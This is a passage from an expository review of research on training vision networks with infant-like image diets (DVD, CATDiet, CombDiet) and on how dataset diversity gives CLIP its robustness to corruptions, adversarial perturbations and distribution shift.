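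Only attacks can show how much these effects contribute to adversarial robustness. Kong and Norcia's result on headcam frames is encouraging, but their networks differed in much more than continuity. Cai and colleagues' control is more informative because its two networks train on the same videos and differ only in whether the loss matches neighbouring frames or crops of one frame. They tested both networks on noise, blur and other corruptions, but ran no optimised attack. A white-box attack on these networks, at several perturbation sizes, would measure how much continuity adds to their adversarial robustness.

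## Training in the order in which infant vision matures

Newborns have blurred, pale, low-contrast vision that takes months to years to reach adult quality. The networks trained on headcam or web video, however, received images of the same quality throughout training.

Some researchers think infants' poor early vision is useful. A learner who can't make out fur has to recognise a cat by its outline and the arrangement of its large parts. If the learner keeps relying on shape once its sight sharpens, it will be using features that survive noise, blur and changes of texture better than fine detail does. This might also offer some protection against adversarial perturbations, which often consist of faint, fine patterns.

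### Evidence from cataract patients

The idea came largely from people born with cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye. When surgeons remove the cataracts months or years after birth, the patient first sees clearly with eyes more mature than a newborn's, and so skips the blurriest and palest stage of normal vision.

These patients have lasting difficulties that fit the idea. Some can tell faces apart by local features, such as the shape of an eye, but miss changes in how the features are arranged. In a Vision Sciences Society talk, researchers described 16 patients followed from before surgery until many months afterwards. The patients were poor at visual grouping (seeing separate elements as parts of one whole) and did not improve on any of the grouping cues, although their other visual abilities improved.

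Colour shows a similar pattern. Project Prakash, run by Pawan Sinha's laboratory at MIT, treats children in India for reversible blindness. According to Neuroscience News' *Blurry Beginnings Shape Brain's Visual Pathways*, children whose cataracts the project had removed recognised objects markedly less well in black and white than in colour. Newborns' colour-sensitive cells are immature, so a typical infant learns from brightness first. The treated children had colour from the start of their recovered vision and may have come to depend on it.

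All of these findings have another possible explanation. A child with dense cataracts misses the blurry stage, but also spends months or years with almost no patterned vision. The lasting deficits may come from this deprivation, perhaps during a period when the brain needs patterned input, rather than from the sharpness of the first clear images. Researchers can't give a healthy infant adult vision at birth to test which explanation is right, so they have turned to neural networks.

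### Networks that started with blur

In 2018, Lukas Vogelsang, Sinha and others trained a network to recognise faces, first on blurred pictures and then on sharp ones. It learned to combine information over larger areas of the image than a network trained only on sharp faces, and it worked across a wider range of resolutions. Katzhendler and Weinshall replied a year later, arguing for a "potential upside" of high initial acuity.

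In 2021, Jang and Tong trained networks on faces or objects while gradually reducing the blur in the pictures. The networks trained on faces stayed robust to blur after the pictures became sharp, but those trained on objects lost this robustness. Early blur alone therefore did not explain why adults recognise blurry objects. In 2024, they trained networks on a mixture of blurred and clear pictures throughout, and these networks relied more on shape and were more robust to several kinds of noise. Because the blurred pictures were not shown first, this result does not show that seeing blur first helps.

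Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, summarise this work as a partial success. The networks became more robust but remained far from human levels of shape bias and robustness. The experiments also imitated only the growth of visual acuity, usually in one or a few abrupt steps. Infants' contrast sensitivity and colour vision mature too, and all three change gradually.

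### The developmental visual diet

Lu and colleagues fitted smooth curves to measurements of human vision from birth to 25 years. They used the curves to alter ordinary training photographs, so that a network receives images of roughly the quality a person of a given age would see. They call this the developmental visual diet, or DVD. It changes the quality and order of the images but keeps the same photographs, and they caution that it does not faithfully copy what infants perceive.

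The first alteration is blur. Eye doctors express acuity as a fraction such as 20/600, which means that a person sees at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 600. Across an object that fills 15 degrees of the view, a person with 20/20 vision can make out about 450 pairs of light and dark stripes, and a person with 20/600 vision about 15. Earlier work had matched 20/600 vision to a Gaussian blur of width $\sigma=4$ pixels in an image 100 pixels wide. Scaling this in proportion gives

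$$\sigma = 4\times\frac{w}{100}\times\frac{v}{600}$$

where $w$ is the width of the image in pixels and $v$ the second number of the acuity fraction. In a standard image of 224 pixels, 20/600 vision becomes a blur of about 9 pixels, 20/100 vision a blur of 1.5 pixels and 20/20 vision a blur of 0.3, which is almost invisible.

The second alteration removes faint patterns. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, some coarse and some fine, each with its own strength. Lu and colleagues delete every wave pattern whose strength falls below a threshold for that age, then rebuild the image from the rest. We can write the rule as

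$$\hat I_t(u)=\begin{cases}\hat I(u) & \text{if } P(u)\ge\theta_t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad \theta_t=\beta\,P_{\max}\,g_\lambda(C_t)$$

Here $\hat I(u)$ is the wave pattern $u$ in the original image, $P(u)$ is its strength, and $P_{\max}$ is the strength of the strongest pattern. $C_t$ is human contrast sensitivity at age $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number $\beta$ sets the threshold at birth, and $g_\lambda$ is a function that lowers the threshold as sensitivity grows, at a rate that depends on $\lambda$.

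For example, a plain grey picture might have a brightness of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, with faint stripes across it. If $\beta$ is 0.0001 and strength means power, the stripes disappear at the start of training when their brightness varies by less than 0.01 on either side of the average. Stronger stripes survive, however fine they are. Blur, by contrast, removes fine detail, including sharp, high-contrast edges.

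The third alteration is the simplest. It mixes the colour image with a grey copy of itself:

$$I_t=(1-S_t)\,I_{\text{gray}}+S_t\,I_{\text{RGB}}$$

The mixing factor $S_t$ is colour sensitivity at age $t$, from 0 for a newborn to 1 for an adult. At $S_t=0.3$, a strong red (RGB 200, 40, 40) becomes a brownish grey (about 122, 74, 74).

A setting called $\alpha$ gives the number of months the simulated person ages in one epoch, which is one run through the training images. Training lasts 300 epochs, so at one month per epoch the simulated age reaches 25 years at the end. At two months per epoch it reaches 25 halfway through, which leaves 150 epochs of adult-quality images. The simulated first year then takes six epochs, or about 9 million image presentations when the dataset has 1.5 million images. Lu and colleagues use $\alpha$ to adjust how much immature vision the network gets, and they do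 not claim that the schedule matches an infant's waking time or number of views.

### Shape bias and its price

Lu and colleagues tried 48 combinations of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ with a ResNet-50 on mini-ecoset, a set of 280,000 labelled photographs. More immature vision generally meant a higher shape bias and lower accuracy. They picked three settings, one favouring recognition performance (DVD-P), one favouring shape (DVD-S) and one balancing the two (DVD-B). They then used these settings without further tuning on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories.

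| Training | Months per epoch | $\beta$ | $\lambda$ | Shape bias, mini-ecoset | Shape bias, ecoset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | | | | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| DVD-P | 4 | 0.0004 | 50 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| DVD-B | 2 | 0.0001 | 150 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| DVD-S | 1 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

People score between about 0.88 and 0.97 depending on age, so DVD-S falls in the human range. On ecoset, the standard network got 63.0% of ordinary pictures right. DVD-P got 65.0%, so it gained shape bias without losing accuracy, while DVD-B lost 4.3 points. The pattern held for ImageNet, for eight other architectures and for networks that learned without labels.

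The shape-bias scores have two weaknesses. Lu and colleagues chose the settings partly by shape bias on the same kind of pictures, with conflicting shape and texture, that they used for the reported scores, so the mini-ecoset scores are probably a little too high. The larger weakness is that the measure ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. A network that names the shape in 30 pictures out of 100, the texture in 3 and something else in 67 has a shape bias of 0.91, whereas a person with that score names the shape nearly every time.

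A second test suffers less from this problem because every picture counts toward the score. IllusionBench contains 6,874 images in which a scene, such as a forest or a market, forms the outline of an object, such as a teapot. DVD-S, trained on ImageNet, named the object in 36.2% of the images, compared with 8.7% for the standard ResNet-50 and 17.1% for the best vision transformer, a type of network that compares patches of an image with one another. Its answers matched the scene 20.1% of the time, compared with roughly 60% for other models.

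DVD-S also beat three large commercial or open models that accept images, GPT-4o (15.2%), Gemini 2.0 Flash (21.2%) and Llama 4 Scout (12.5%). This comparison is less informative because Lu and colleagues instructed these models to act as an ImageNet classifier and pick one label from a list of 1,000, without mentioning a hidden shape. Answering "forest" for a forest in the form of a teapot isn't an obvious mistake under that instruction. Even DVD-S, at 36.2%, failed to recognise most of the shapes, which Lu and colleagues say people find effortlessly.

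### Natural corruptions

Lu and colleagues tested DVD-B on 16 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, rain, snow, pixelation and compression, each at five severities. The test pictures were otherwise sharp and in full colour, so any robustness had to come from what the network had learned in training. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that at high severities DVD-B was about twice as accurate as the standard network on noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as accurate on image-quality problems such as pixelation. Its accuracy also fell with increasing blur in roughly the same way as human accuracy.

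These ratios can make a gain look larger than it is, because the standard network's accuracy is low at high severities. A rise from 10% to 20% doubles accuracy, but the network still misclassifies four out of five images. Some of the corruptions also resemble the diet. A network trained on blurred images should do well on blur, and one trained on images without faint patterns has learned to classify images without the patterns that noise disturbs most. The gains on weather effects are better evidence of general robustness, since rain and snow resemble nothing in the diet.

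Lu and colleagues trained both the standard network and the DVD network on images with the same random alterations, including blur, greyscale, rotation and changes of brightness. DVD therefore provided something that these common alterations did not.

To find out which part of the diet was responsible, they trained networks on every combination of the three alterations. Contrast alone produced a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.85 for the full diet in this experiment. Blur alone produced 0.41, and blur with colour 0.44, a little above the standard network's 0.34. Contrast also contributed most to robustness against corruptions. Blur and colour helped with some kinds of blur and with JPEG compression, but did little against noise or weather.

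This finding goes against the earlier emphasis on blur. Lu and colleagues explain it by dividing the coarse patterns in an image into strong ones, which preserve the object's overall structure, and weak ones, which look like leftover texture with little recognisable shape. Blur keeps both, but a contrast threshold removes the weak ones, so the network has to learn from the structure. Each network was trained only once, so small differences between them mean little, but the gap between 0.73 and 0.41 is large.

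Infants' contrast sensitivity differs between coarse and fine patterns, so a single threshold simplifies it. Shape bias hardly changed when Lu and colleagues modelled this difference, or when they replaced the abrupt cut-off with a gradual one. The result therefore doesn't depend on exactly how they altered the images, so it also gives little evidence that the precise human curves matter.

### The size of the attacks

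Lu and colleagues also claim that DVD makes networks more resistant to adversarial attacks, which they tested in two ways. In the first group of tests, which they call black-box attacks, they added Gaussian, uniform or salt-and-pepper noise to the pictures. This noise is random rather than designed to exploit the network's weaknesses, so these tests measure robustness to image corruption. The noise is easy to see at the highest setting, 100. If that number is an $\ell_2$ length on a standard image, the noise changes each pixel value by about a quarter of the full brightness range on average. DVD-B was about 80% more accurate than the standard network under the strongest Gaussian and uniform noise and about three times as accurate under salt-and-pepper noise, which is further evidence of natural robustness.

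The second group is real white-box attacks, which include projected gradient descent and two simpler one-step methods. The one-step methods are the fast gradient sign method, which limits the change to each pixel value, and the fast gradient method, which usually limits the $\ell_2$ length of the whole change. The table gives accuracy at the largest budget tested, as reported in an earlier version of the paper.

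| Attack | Largest budget | Standard network | DVD-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.001 per pixel value | 8% | 40% |
| Fast gradient method | 0.3 | 12% | 33% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.001 per pixel value | 7% | 38% |

Versions of the paper differ slightly on the last row, and one gives a rise from 11% to 39%. In either case the improvement is large and holds against an optimised attack, but the budget is tiny. Lu and colleagues do not state the scale of the pixel values, but it is almost certainly 0 to 1, because they list 0.001 beside the budgets 1/255 and 4/255. On that scale, 0.001 is about a quarter of one of the 255 brightness steps, and about a sixteenth of the usual budget of 4/255. Saving the attacked picture as an ordinary image file would erase a change that small, because saving rounds the values to whole brightness steps. The $\ell_2$ budget of 0.3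 is also small, about a twentieth of the greatest $\ell_2$ length that 4/255 allows.

At such a small budget, a network's error rises almost linearly with the size of the change, so a single-step attack does nearly as much damage as one with many steps. This is why the first and last rows of the table are so similar. Multi-step attacks are more powerful mainly at larger budgets, where the relation is less linear and a network's apparent robustness most often collapses.

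A rough calculation extends the result to the usual limit of 4/255. Suppose the attacked networks had the accuracy on unaltered pictures that Lu and colleagues report for ecoset, 63% for the standard network and about 59% for DVD-B. Projected gradient descent with a limit of 0.001 then leaves the standard network with about a ninth of its correct answers and DVD-B with almost two thirds. If every further 0.001 removed the same share of the remaining correct answers, DVD-B could withstand changes about five times as large as the standard network could. At 4/255, it would still keep only about one in a thousand of its correct answers, and it would need about another tenfold gain in tolerance to keep half of them. The assumption of a constant share is crude, and some pictures will be much harder to attack than others.

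Contrast was again the most useful single part of the diet against the white-box attacks. The earlier example of faint stripes suggests why. At the start of training, the threshold removed patterns that varied by less than 0.01, and the attack can change each pixel by at most a tenth of that. A network that learned its first features without such faint patterns may respond less to them later. This does not help against an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 4/255, which is enough to add patterns stronger than the ones the diet removed.

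In the supplement, Lu and colleagues compare DVD-B with adversarially trained networks at budgets of 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255. They report that adversarial training gave resistance to the white-box attacks but transferred poorly to random noise, on which DVD-B did better. Among the natural corruptions, the adversarially trained networks did better on JPEG compression, and DVD-B was as good or better on most of the others. Adversarial training also took much longer and produced a lower shape bias. Lu and colleagues conclude that DVD offers "a more generalizable route to robustness".

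That conclusion is fair for natural changes. For worst-case perturbations, the comparison favours adversarial training, and the attacks they used go no higher than 0.001, the smallest of the three training budgets. They show the results as curves, with three training runs at 0.001 and one each at 1/255 and 4/255. A test at the usual budget with stronger attacks, such as the AutoAttack used on Reznik and colleagues' networks, would show how much of DVD's advantage over standard training remains.

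### CATDiet and CombDiet

Cai and colleagues asked a similar question about networks that learn from video without labels. Their CATDiet combines a colour schedule, a blur schedule and the matching of neighbouring frames discussed in the previous section. It has no separate schedule for contrast, which mattered most in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

The colour schedule has five stages, lasting 10, 7, 6, 5 and 2 epochs. Each image keeps between 20% and 36% of its colour in the first stage and between 84% and 100% in the last. The blur schedule also has five stages, with a blur of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 pixels lasting 10, 6, 6, 3 and 5 epochs. By Lu and colleagues' conversion, a 4-pixel blur on images of this size corresponds to about 20/270 vision. The early stages are long because infants' vision improves quickly at first, though Cai and colleagues compress the whole progression into one simulated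 year.

They trained on the videos of single objects described earlier and tested on ordinary and corrupted pictures of new objects. These are the results for a ResNet trained with SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method:

| Training schedule | Accuracy on clean pictures | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 68.5% | 84.8 |
| Blur only | 55.8% | 86.9 |
| Matching neighbouring frames only | 60.9% | 86.2 |
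| All three (CATDiet) | 72.9% | 72.0 |

The combination lowered errors on corrupted pictures far more than any single part did. It also had the highest accuracy on clean pictures, so some of the drop in mCE may come from the network recognising pictures better in general.

CombDiet turns this into a practical training method. It uses CATDiet for the first 30% of training and then switches to the standard random alterations of label-free learning, while it continues to match neighbouring frames. Cai and colleagues trained it on about 35,000 frames of child S's video from SAYCam. They tested two training methods, SimCLR and DINO, each with a ResNet and a vision transformer (ViT). One control used the same images in the CATDiet phase but shuffled the stages. Another used standard training from beginning to end. Lower figures are better:

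| Network | Corrupted SAYCam frames: CombDiet | Shuffled | Standard | Corrupted ImageNet pictures: CombDiet | Shuffled | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ViT | 79.0 | 85.5 | 86.9 | 71.5 | 80.2 | 77.0 |
| SimCLR, ResNet | 77.1 | 86.4 | 85.7 | 64.8 | 73.2 | 71.3 |
| DINO, ViT | 76.0 | 81.0 | 79.6 | 70.3 | 77.5 | 70.2 |
| DINO, ResNet | 80.4 | 100.3 | 91.8 | 66.7 | 89.6 | 77.4 |

CombDiet did best everywhere except with DINO and a ViT on ImageNet pictures, where it tied with standard training. The ImageNet columns are the stronger evidence because the lower errors on corrupted pictures there can't come from better recognition in general. On clean ImageNet pictures, CombDiet and standard training differed by less than two points for all four networks, and standard training was slightly ahead for two of them. On clean SAYCam frames, CombDiet was up to eight points more accurate,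 which explains part of its lead on corrupted ones.

The results on shape are weaker. Cai and colleagues describe CombDiet's shape bias as human-like, but their figures range from 19% to 45%, while people score above 85%. They also measured shape bias slightly differently and used only three object categories, so their figures are not directly comparable with Lu and colleagues'. On silhouettes of the same three categories, where guessing gives 33%, the SimCLR ResNet got 41.1% right after CombDiet and 54.4% after standard training. The DINO ViT did better with CombDiet, at 62.2% against 51.1%. Silhouettes contain only shape, so a method that reliably taught shape should have helped the ResNet too.

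Results also varied when Cai and colleagues trained on videos of single objects instead of a child's recordings. In the supplement, the SimCLR ViT shows no gain from CombDiet on corrupted pictures of ten categories (68.0 against 67.8). With 50 categories, the DINO ResNet was about five points less accurate on clean pictures with CombDiet than with standard training, and almost equal on corrupted ones. The gain in mCE across all the networks was statistically significant, but individual networks did not always improve. Cai and colleagues designed the method for videos with one large object in the centre, and they say its value in cluttered scenes is still an open question.

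They also report two resemblances to biology. During CATDiet training, a measure of how sensitive the network's output is to small changes in its weights rose and then fell, like the density of connections in a macaque's visual cortex as the animal grows. The network could judge which of two objects was nearer in three rendered scenes based on the "visual cliff", a glass platform over a drop that year-old infants avoid crossing. Three scenes are too few to support a strong conclusion, and neither result concerns robustness. Cai and colleagues did not test any of these networks with adversarial attacks.

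### Experience or data augmentation

Data augmentation is the usual random cropping, blurring and recolouring of training images. DVD and CATDiet also blur images and weaken their colours. Ordinary augmentation has no set order, so DVD and CATDiet test developmental experience only if the order of the images matters.

Lu and colleagues tested this by shuffling the levels of blur, contrast and colour across training, so that the network received the same mixture of images in a random sequence. The shuffled network chose texture more often and shape less often, and after the first 20 simulated months its shape bias stayed clearly below that of the network trained in order. They repeated the comparison with three training runs each. The order therefore contributes to shape bias, but they ran this control only for shape bias, so how much order contributes to the gains on corruptions is unknown.

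Cai and colleagues' colour schedule allows a rough estimate of how much of the gain in robustness to corruptions comes from augmentation and how much from order. A network trained on full-colour images throughout had an mCE of 90.8, compared with 87.3 for one trained on all the colour stages shuffled together and 84.8 for one trained on them in the infant order. For colour at least, augmentation with pale images therefore accounts for 3.5 points of the 6-point gain, and the order accounts for the other 2.5. A network trained on the stages in reverse, from colour to grey, did worst, at 94.1.

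The full-colour network in this comparison was a weak baseline because its training images had no colour alterations. Two crops of the same frame usually share their colours, so a network trained to match them can succeed partly by comparing colours and learn less about objects. Pale images and the random colour changes in standard contrastive training both remove this shortcut. CombDiet faced a harder test because the standard training it was compared with already included those changes. Its degraded images helped only when they came in the right order. On corrupted ImageNet pictures, the ordered version did better than standard training for three of the four networks and tied for the fourth, while the shuffled version did worse for all four.

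Not all of the shuffled networks are good controls, though. With 50 object categories, the shuffled DINO ViT reached only 16.8% accuracy on clean pictures, compared with 80.4% for standard training. Its training had largely failed, perhaps because DINO is unstable when heavily degraded images arrive at random. A large lead over it is therefore weak evidence that infant-like order helps.

In the SimCLR experiments, Cai and colleagues also changed the temperature $\tau$ from stage to stage, which sets how heavily a contrastive network weighs the most similar wrong matches. They list this schedule for their diets but not for the controls. If the controls used a fixed value, some of the apparent effect of order would come from $\tau$. The infant order still had the advantage in the DINO experiments, which used one fixed temperature for every diet, so the schedule can't be the whole explanation.

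The exact timing of the stages seems to matter much less than their order. With stages of equal length instead of long early ones, the SimCLR ViT's clean accuracy fell from 62.8% to 62.6% for the colour schedule, from 54.4% to 54.0% for the blur schedule, and by two points for the full CATDiet. Lu and colleagues likewise got high shape bias with three quite different speeds of development. These results make it harder to argue that evolution tuned the human timetable for robustness, though a rough progression from poor to good images would be enough for the experience hypothesis.

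Progressing from simple images to detailed ones may work as a general rule for training that has little to do with infants. Cai and colleagues compared CombDiet with two other methods that vary how images are altered. PAPN matches views with increasingly strong alterations across successive layers of the network, and MADAug adapts its alterations during training. CombDiet beat both, with an mCE of 58.7 against 67.4 for PAPN and 101.6 for MADAug. But PAPN was designed for telling apart very similar categories and MADAug for learning with labels, so neither closely matched this task.

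The order and quality of images are still part of visual experience, and a child gets both without a developer's help. These experiments show that a network can become more robust to natural changes when its training images improve roughly as an infant's vision does, even if the images are ordinary photographs. For worst-case perturbations, the only evidence is DVD's gains at a quarter of a brightness step. Neither group attacked a network trained on the images in shuffled order, so those gains could come entirely from training on images without faint patterns, whatever the order.

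## Large, diverse datasets and robustness to distribution shift

Headcam video shows the same few rooms and objects over and over, and the diets in the previous section changed the quality and order of images without adding new subjects. By contrast, OpenAI's CLIP network learned from 400 million captioned images from the internet, which show far more places, objects and artistic styles than any child sees. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, calculate that viewing the 12.8 billion images CLIP received in training, counting repeats, would take 405 years at one image per second. Although no child has this much visual experience, CLIP can show whether a large and varied enough set of images makes a network robust.

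### Effective robustness

As with the networks trained on child S's video, a high score on shifted images may only reflect better recognition in general. To account for this, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, first worked out what score to expect. For 78 networks trained on ImageNet in the standard way, they plotted accuracy on the ordinary test set against accuracy on ImageNetV2, the copy of the test set that Recht and colleagues built. After a logit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line ($r^2=1.00$).

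Effective robustness is a network's height above this line:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f)),\qquad \text{logit}\,\beta(x)=a\,\text{logit}(x)+b$$

$\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of network $f$ on ordinary test images, $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on shifted images, and $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy the line predicts for a network with ordinary accuracy $x$. The logit of $x$ is $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted numbers. An ordinary network has an effective robustness of about zero.

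We can roughly estimate the line for ImageNetV2 from two published figures. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, put the usual loss at 12 points, which we assume applies to a network with ResNet-50's accuracy of about 76%. Taori and colleagues' line predicts a loss of 8.6 points for Noisy Student, which has an accuracy of 88.3%. These figures give $a\approx0.91$ and $b\approx-0.48$.

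In an example from Taori and colleagues, one network gets 80% of ordinary pictures right and 75% of shifted ones, while a second gets 90% and 76%. The rough line predicts shifted accuracies of 69% and 82%, so the first network has an effective robustness of about +6 points and the second about −6. The second recognises slightly more shifted pictures than the first, but fewer than we would expect from its ordinary accuracy.

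People do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. A network with 76% accuracy on ImageNet would therefore need an effective robustness of about 12 points to do the same.

A poor network can have high effective robustness, because a method may lower both accuracies and still lift the network above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method produces, $\tau(f')=\text{acc}_2(f')-\text{acc}_2(f)$, where $f'$ is the network with the method and $f$ the same network without it. On the test with neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them were 8.5 points less accurate on the hard cases than the same architecture without adversarial training. A useful method has to score above zero on both measures.

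### The state of the field in 2020

Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks under 213 conditions. Of these, 86 used a method meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training, altering the training images or changing the architecture. The tests included seven natural distribution shifts, among them ImageNetV2, neighbouring video frames and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from random viewpoints, at odd angles and against random backgrounds.

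Most of the methods gave little or no effective robustness on these shifts, and many worked only on the altered images they were designed for. Across the networks that did not use standard training, robustness to corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 ($r=0.24$), and robustness to optimised attacks did not correlate with it ($r=-0.05$). A network that handles blur and noise well may therefore be no better than others on a new set of photographs. This matters for the infant-like diets because Lu and colleagues and Cai and colleagues measured robustness mainly with corruptions.

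Training on larger and more diverse data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and its gains on new photographs were small. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points. Networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures reached 1.5 points, and Noisy Student, which used 300 million extra images from Google's JFT collection, reached 1.1. A ResNet-101 trained on JFT scored −0.23. The gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, where extra data added up to 29.1 points. Taori and colleagues concluded that even 1,000 times more data was far from closing the gap, and that robustness on real images would probably need new algorithms.

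### How CLIP gained robustness

CLIP appeared the following year. It consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a caption. Training uses a contrastive loss much like VITO's, except that the matching pair is an image and its caption instead of two video frames. Afterwards, CLIP can sort pictures into categories without training on any labelled examples of them, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a cup", and CLIP picks the one that fits the picture best:

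$$\hat y(x)=\arg\max_k\; z(x)\cdot t_k$$

where $z(x)$ is the output for image $x$ and $t_k$ the output for the caption of category $k$.

Radford and colleagues compared this version to a linear probe trained on CLIP's features, using all of ImageNet's labelled training pictures. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | Sketches |
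|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 88.3 | 80.2 | 84.9 | 74.7 | 68.5 | 47.6 |
| CLIP with ImageNet probe | 85.4 | 75.9 | 75.3 | 84.2 | 66.2 | 57.4 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.2 | 70.1 | 77.2 | 88.9 | 72.3 | 60.2 |

The columns are not equally hard, because ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R have only 200 categories. Zero-shot CLIP was 12 points behind Noisy Student on ImageNet, but ahead on renditions, ObjectNet and sketches. On ImageNetV2, our rough line gives 64% for a network with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy, so CLIP's effective robustness is about 6 points, half of what it would need to lose no accuracy. Across all seven natural shifts, Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP networks closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift.

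The probe raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. The probe helped much on only one shifted set, ImageNetV2. The rough line predicts 75.5% there for a network this accurate on ImageNet, so the effective robustness is less than half a point. Radford and colleagues don't know for certain why this happens. One possibility is that the probe learns to use regularities that hold only in ImageNet's photographs.

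The two versions of CLIP have the same features from the same images, so the way a classifier uses the features can hide much of the robustness that training produced. Many of the experiments on headcam and web video measured robustness with a probe fitted to labelled photographs or frames, so they may have underestimated what the networks learned.

Some of CLIP's advantage came from its flexible captions rather than from diverse images. The captions let it use each test's own category names. For the category "person" in one video test, an ImageNet network has to combine its scores for a baseball player, a bridegroom and a scuba diver, because ImageNet has no general category for people. Switching to the tests' own names raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, with most of the gain on a few tests.

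### Separating the data from the language and the loss

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, so Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of its robustness: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the captions used in training, the captions used in testing, and the contrastive loss.

To isolate the effect of captions, they needed pictures that had both captions and category labels. Much of ImageNet came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they retrieved the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. In 94% of cases, this text included the name of the picture's category. They then trained one network on the pictures and text with CLIP's method, and trained the same image network as an ordinary classifier on the pictures and labels.

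The classifier got 48.7% of ImageNet's test pictures right and the caption network 31.5%. Their accuracies on the shifted sets lay roughly on the same line. For example, the caption network got 24.0% on ImageNetV2, where our rough line predicts about 23%. Giving the caption network OpenAI's text network, already trained on 400 million captions, raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

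The second experiment instead removed the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset of 14.8 million captioned Flickr photographs known to make CLIP more robust. Fang and colleagues trained a network on the photographs alone with SimCLR, the contrastive method from the previous section. They then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet categories, kept the 1.7 million photographs whose title or description contained exactly one, and trained the network further on these as an ordinary classifier. Its accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on all the photographs and captions. The two networks had similar effective robustness, and networks trained on YFCC had consistently more of it than networks trained on ImageNet.

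The other possible causes explained little. More than a hundred tests tried different captions with the same trained CLIP network. Some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by making the network less accurate. Mixing in random guesses has the same effect, because guessing is equally inaccurate on ordinary and shifted pictures. Networks trained with several contrastive methods on ImageNet pictures without captions had little or no effective robustness. As for size, earlier work had shown that training on a random part of a dataset changes a network's accuracy but not its effective robustness.

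Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust mainly because it was trained on more diverse images, and that language helps mostly by making such images easy to collect, since nobody has to label them. The first experiment supports the claim about language well because it compares two training methods on the same images. The evidence for diversity is less direct. The researchers switched the training images from ImageNet's to YFCC's but did not measure either set's diversity, and the two sets differ in other ways. Both come largely from Flickr, so the important difference may be how people selected the images. ImageNet's collectors looked for examples of 1,000 categories, while YFCC also contains whatever else Flickr users photographed and described in English.

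The networks in these experiments were also far less accurate than CLIP, scoring 31–49% on ImageNet against CLIP's 76%. The comparison assumes that effective robustness means the same thing at such different accuracies.

### Quantity and diversity

To separate quantity from diversity, Taori and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet, ranging from half to one thirty-second of its pictures. The networks trained on fewer pictures were less accurate, but they stayed on the same line relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on ImageNetV2. Limiting the training set to 500, 250 or 125 categories gave the same result. However, these experiments only made ImageNet smaller. Taori and colleagues suggest that extra data might start to help robustness once a network is close to its maximum accuracy on ordinary pictures, which networks trained on fewer ImageNet pictures never reach.

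The large networks' scores also suggest that which images a network is trained on matters more than how many. The network trained on 11,000 categories from the full ImageNet collection, which has about 14 million images, had more effective robustness than either network trained on 300 million. The networks also differed in architecture and training, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Radford and colleagues instead held dataset size fixed, training one network on YFCC photographs and another on an equal number of images from CLIP's own web collection. Averaged over many zero-shot tests, the two were almost equally accurate, at 29.6% and 30.0%. But the YFCC network scored 48.6% on flower species, compared with 21.7% for the other, and only 3.8% on car models, compared with 10.9%. Radford and colleagues suspect this is because photographers take many pictures of birds and flowers, while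 cars are more common in the web collection. Changing the mix of images but not their number affected what the networks could recognise, though these tests measured accuracy on specialised subjects and not robustness to shifts.

Another worry is that CLIP's 400 million training images, collected from the web, may include the test pictures. Radford and colleagues trained a separate network to detect near-copies and compared CLIP's accuracy on test pictures with and without a close match. Across 35 test sets, the median share of matched pictures was 2.2%. The largest gain in accuracy from the overlap was 0.6 points, on a test of bird species, and most sets changed by 0.1 points or less. ObjectNet had no matches because its pictures were too new to be in the training data. The detector may have missed some copies, since nobody could check its results against all 400 million images.

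A training set can still contain pictures of the same kind as the test images after copies are removed. Radford and colleagues think CLIP did so well on ImageNet-R because its training data included a lot of art and other creative images. A painting of a dog may therefore hardly be a distribution shift for CLIP. CLIP can do poorly when its training data lacks similar images. It read only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, fewer than a very simple classifier working directly on the pixels, and a search of its training data found almost no similar images. Radford and colleagues conclude that CLIP does little about the underlying brittleness of neural networks. They say its approach depends instead on the assumption "that all data will be effectively in-distribution", which they call naive.

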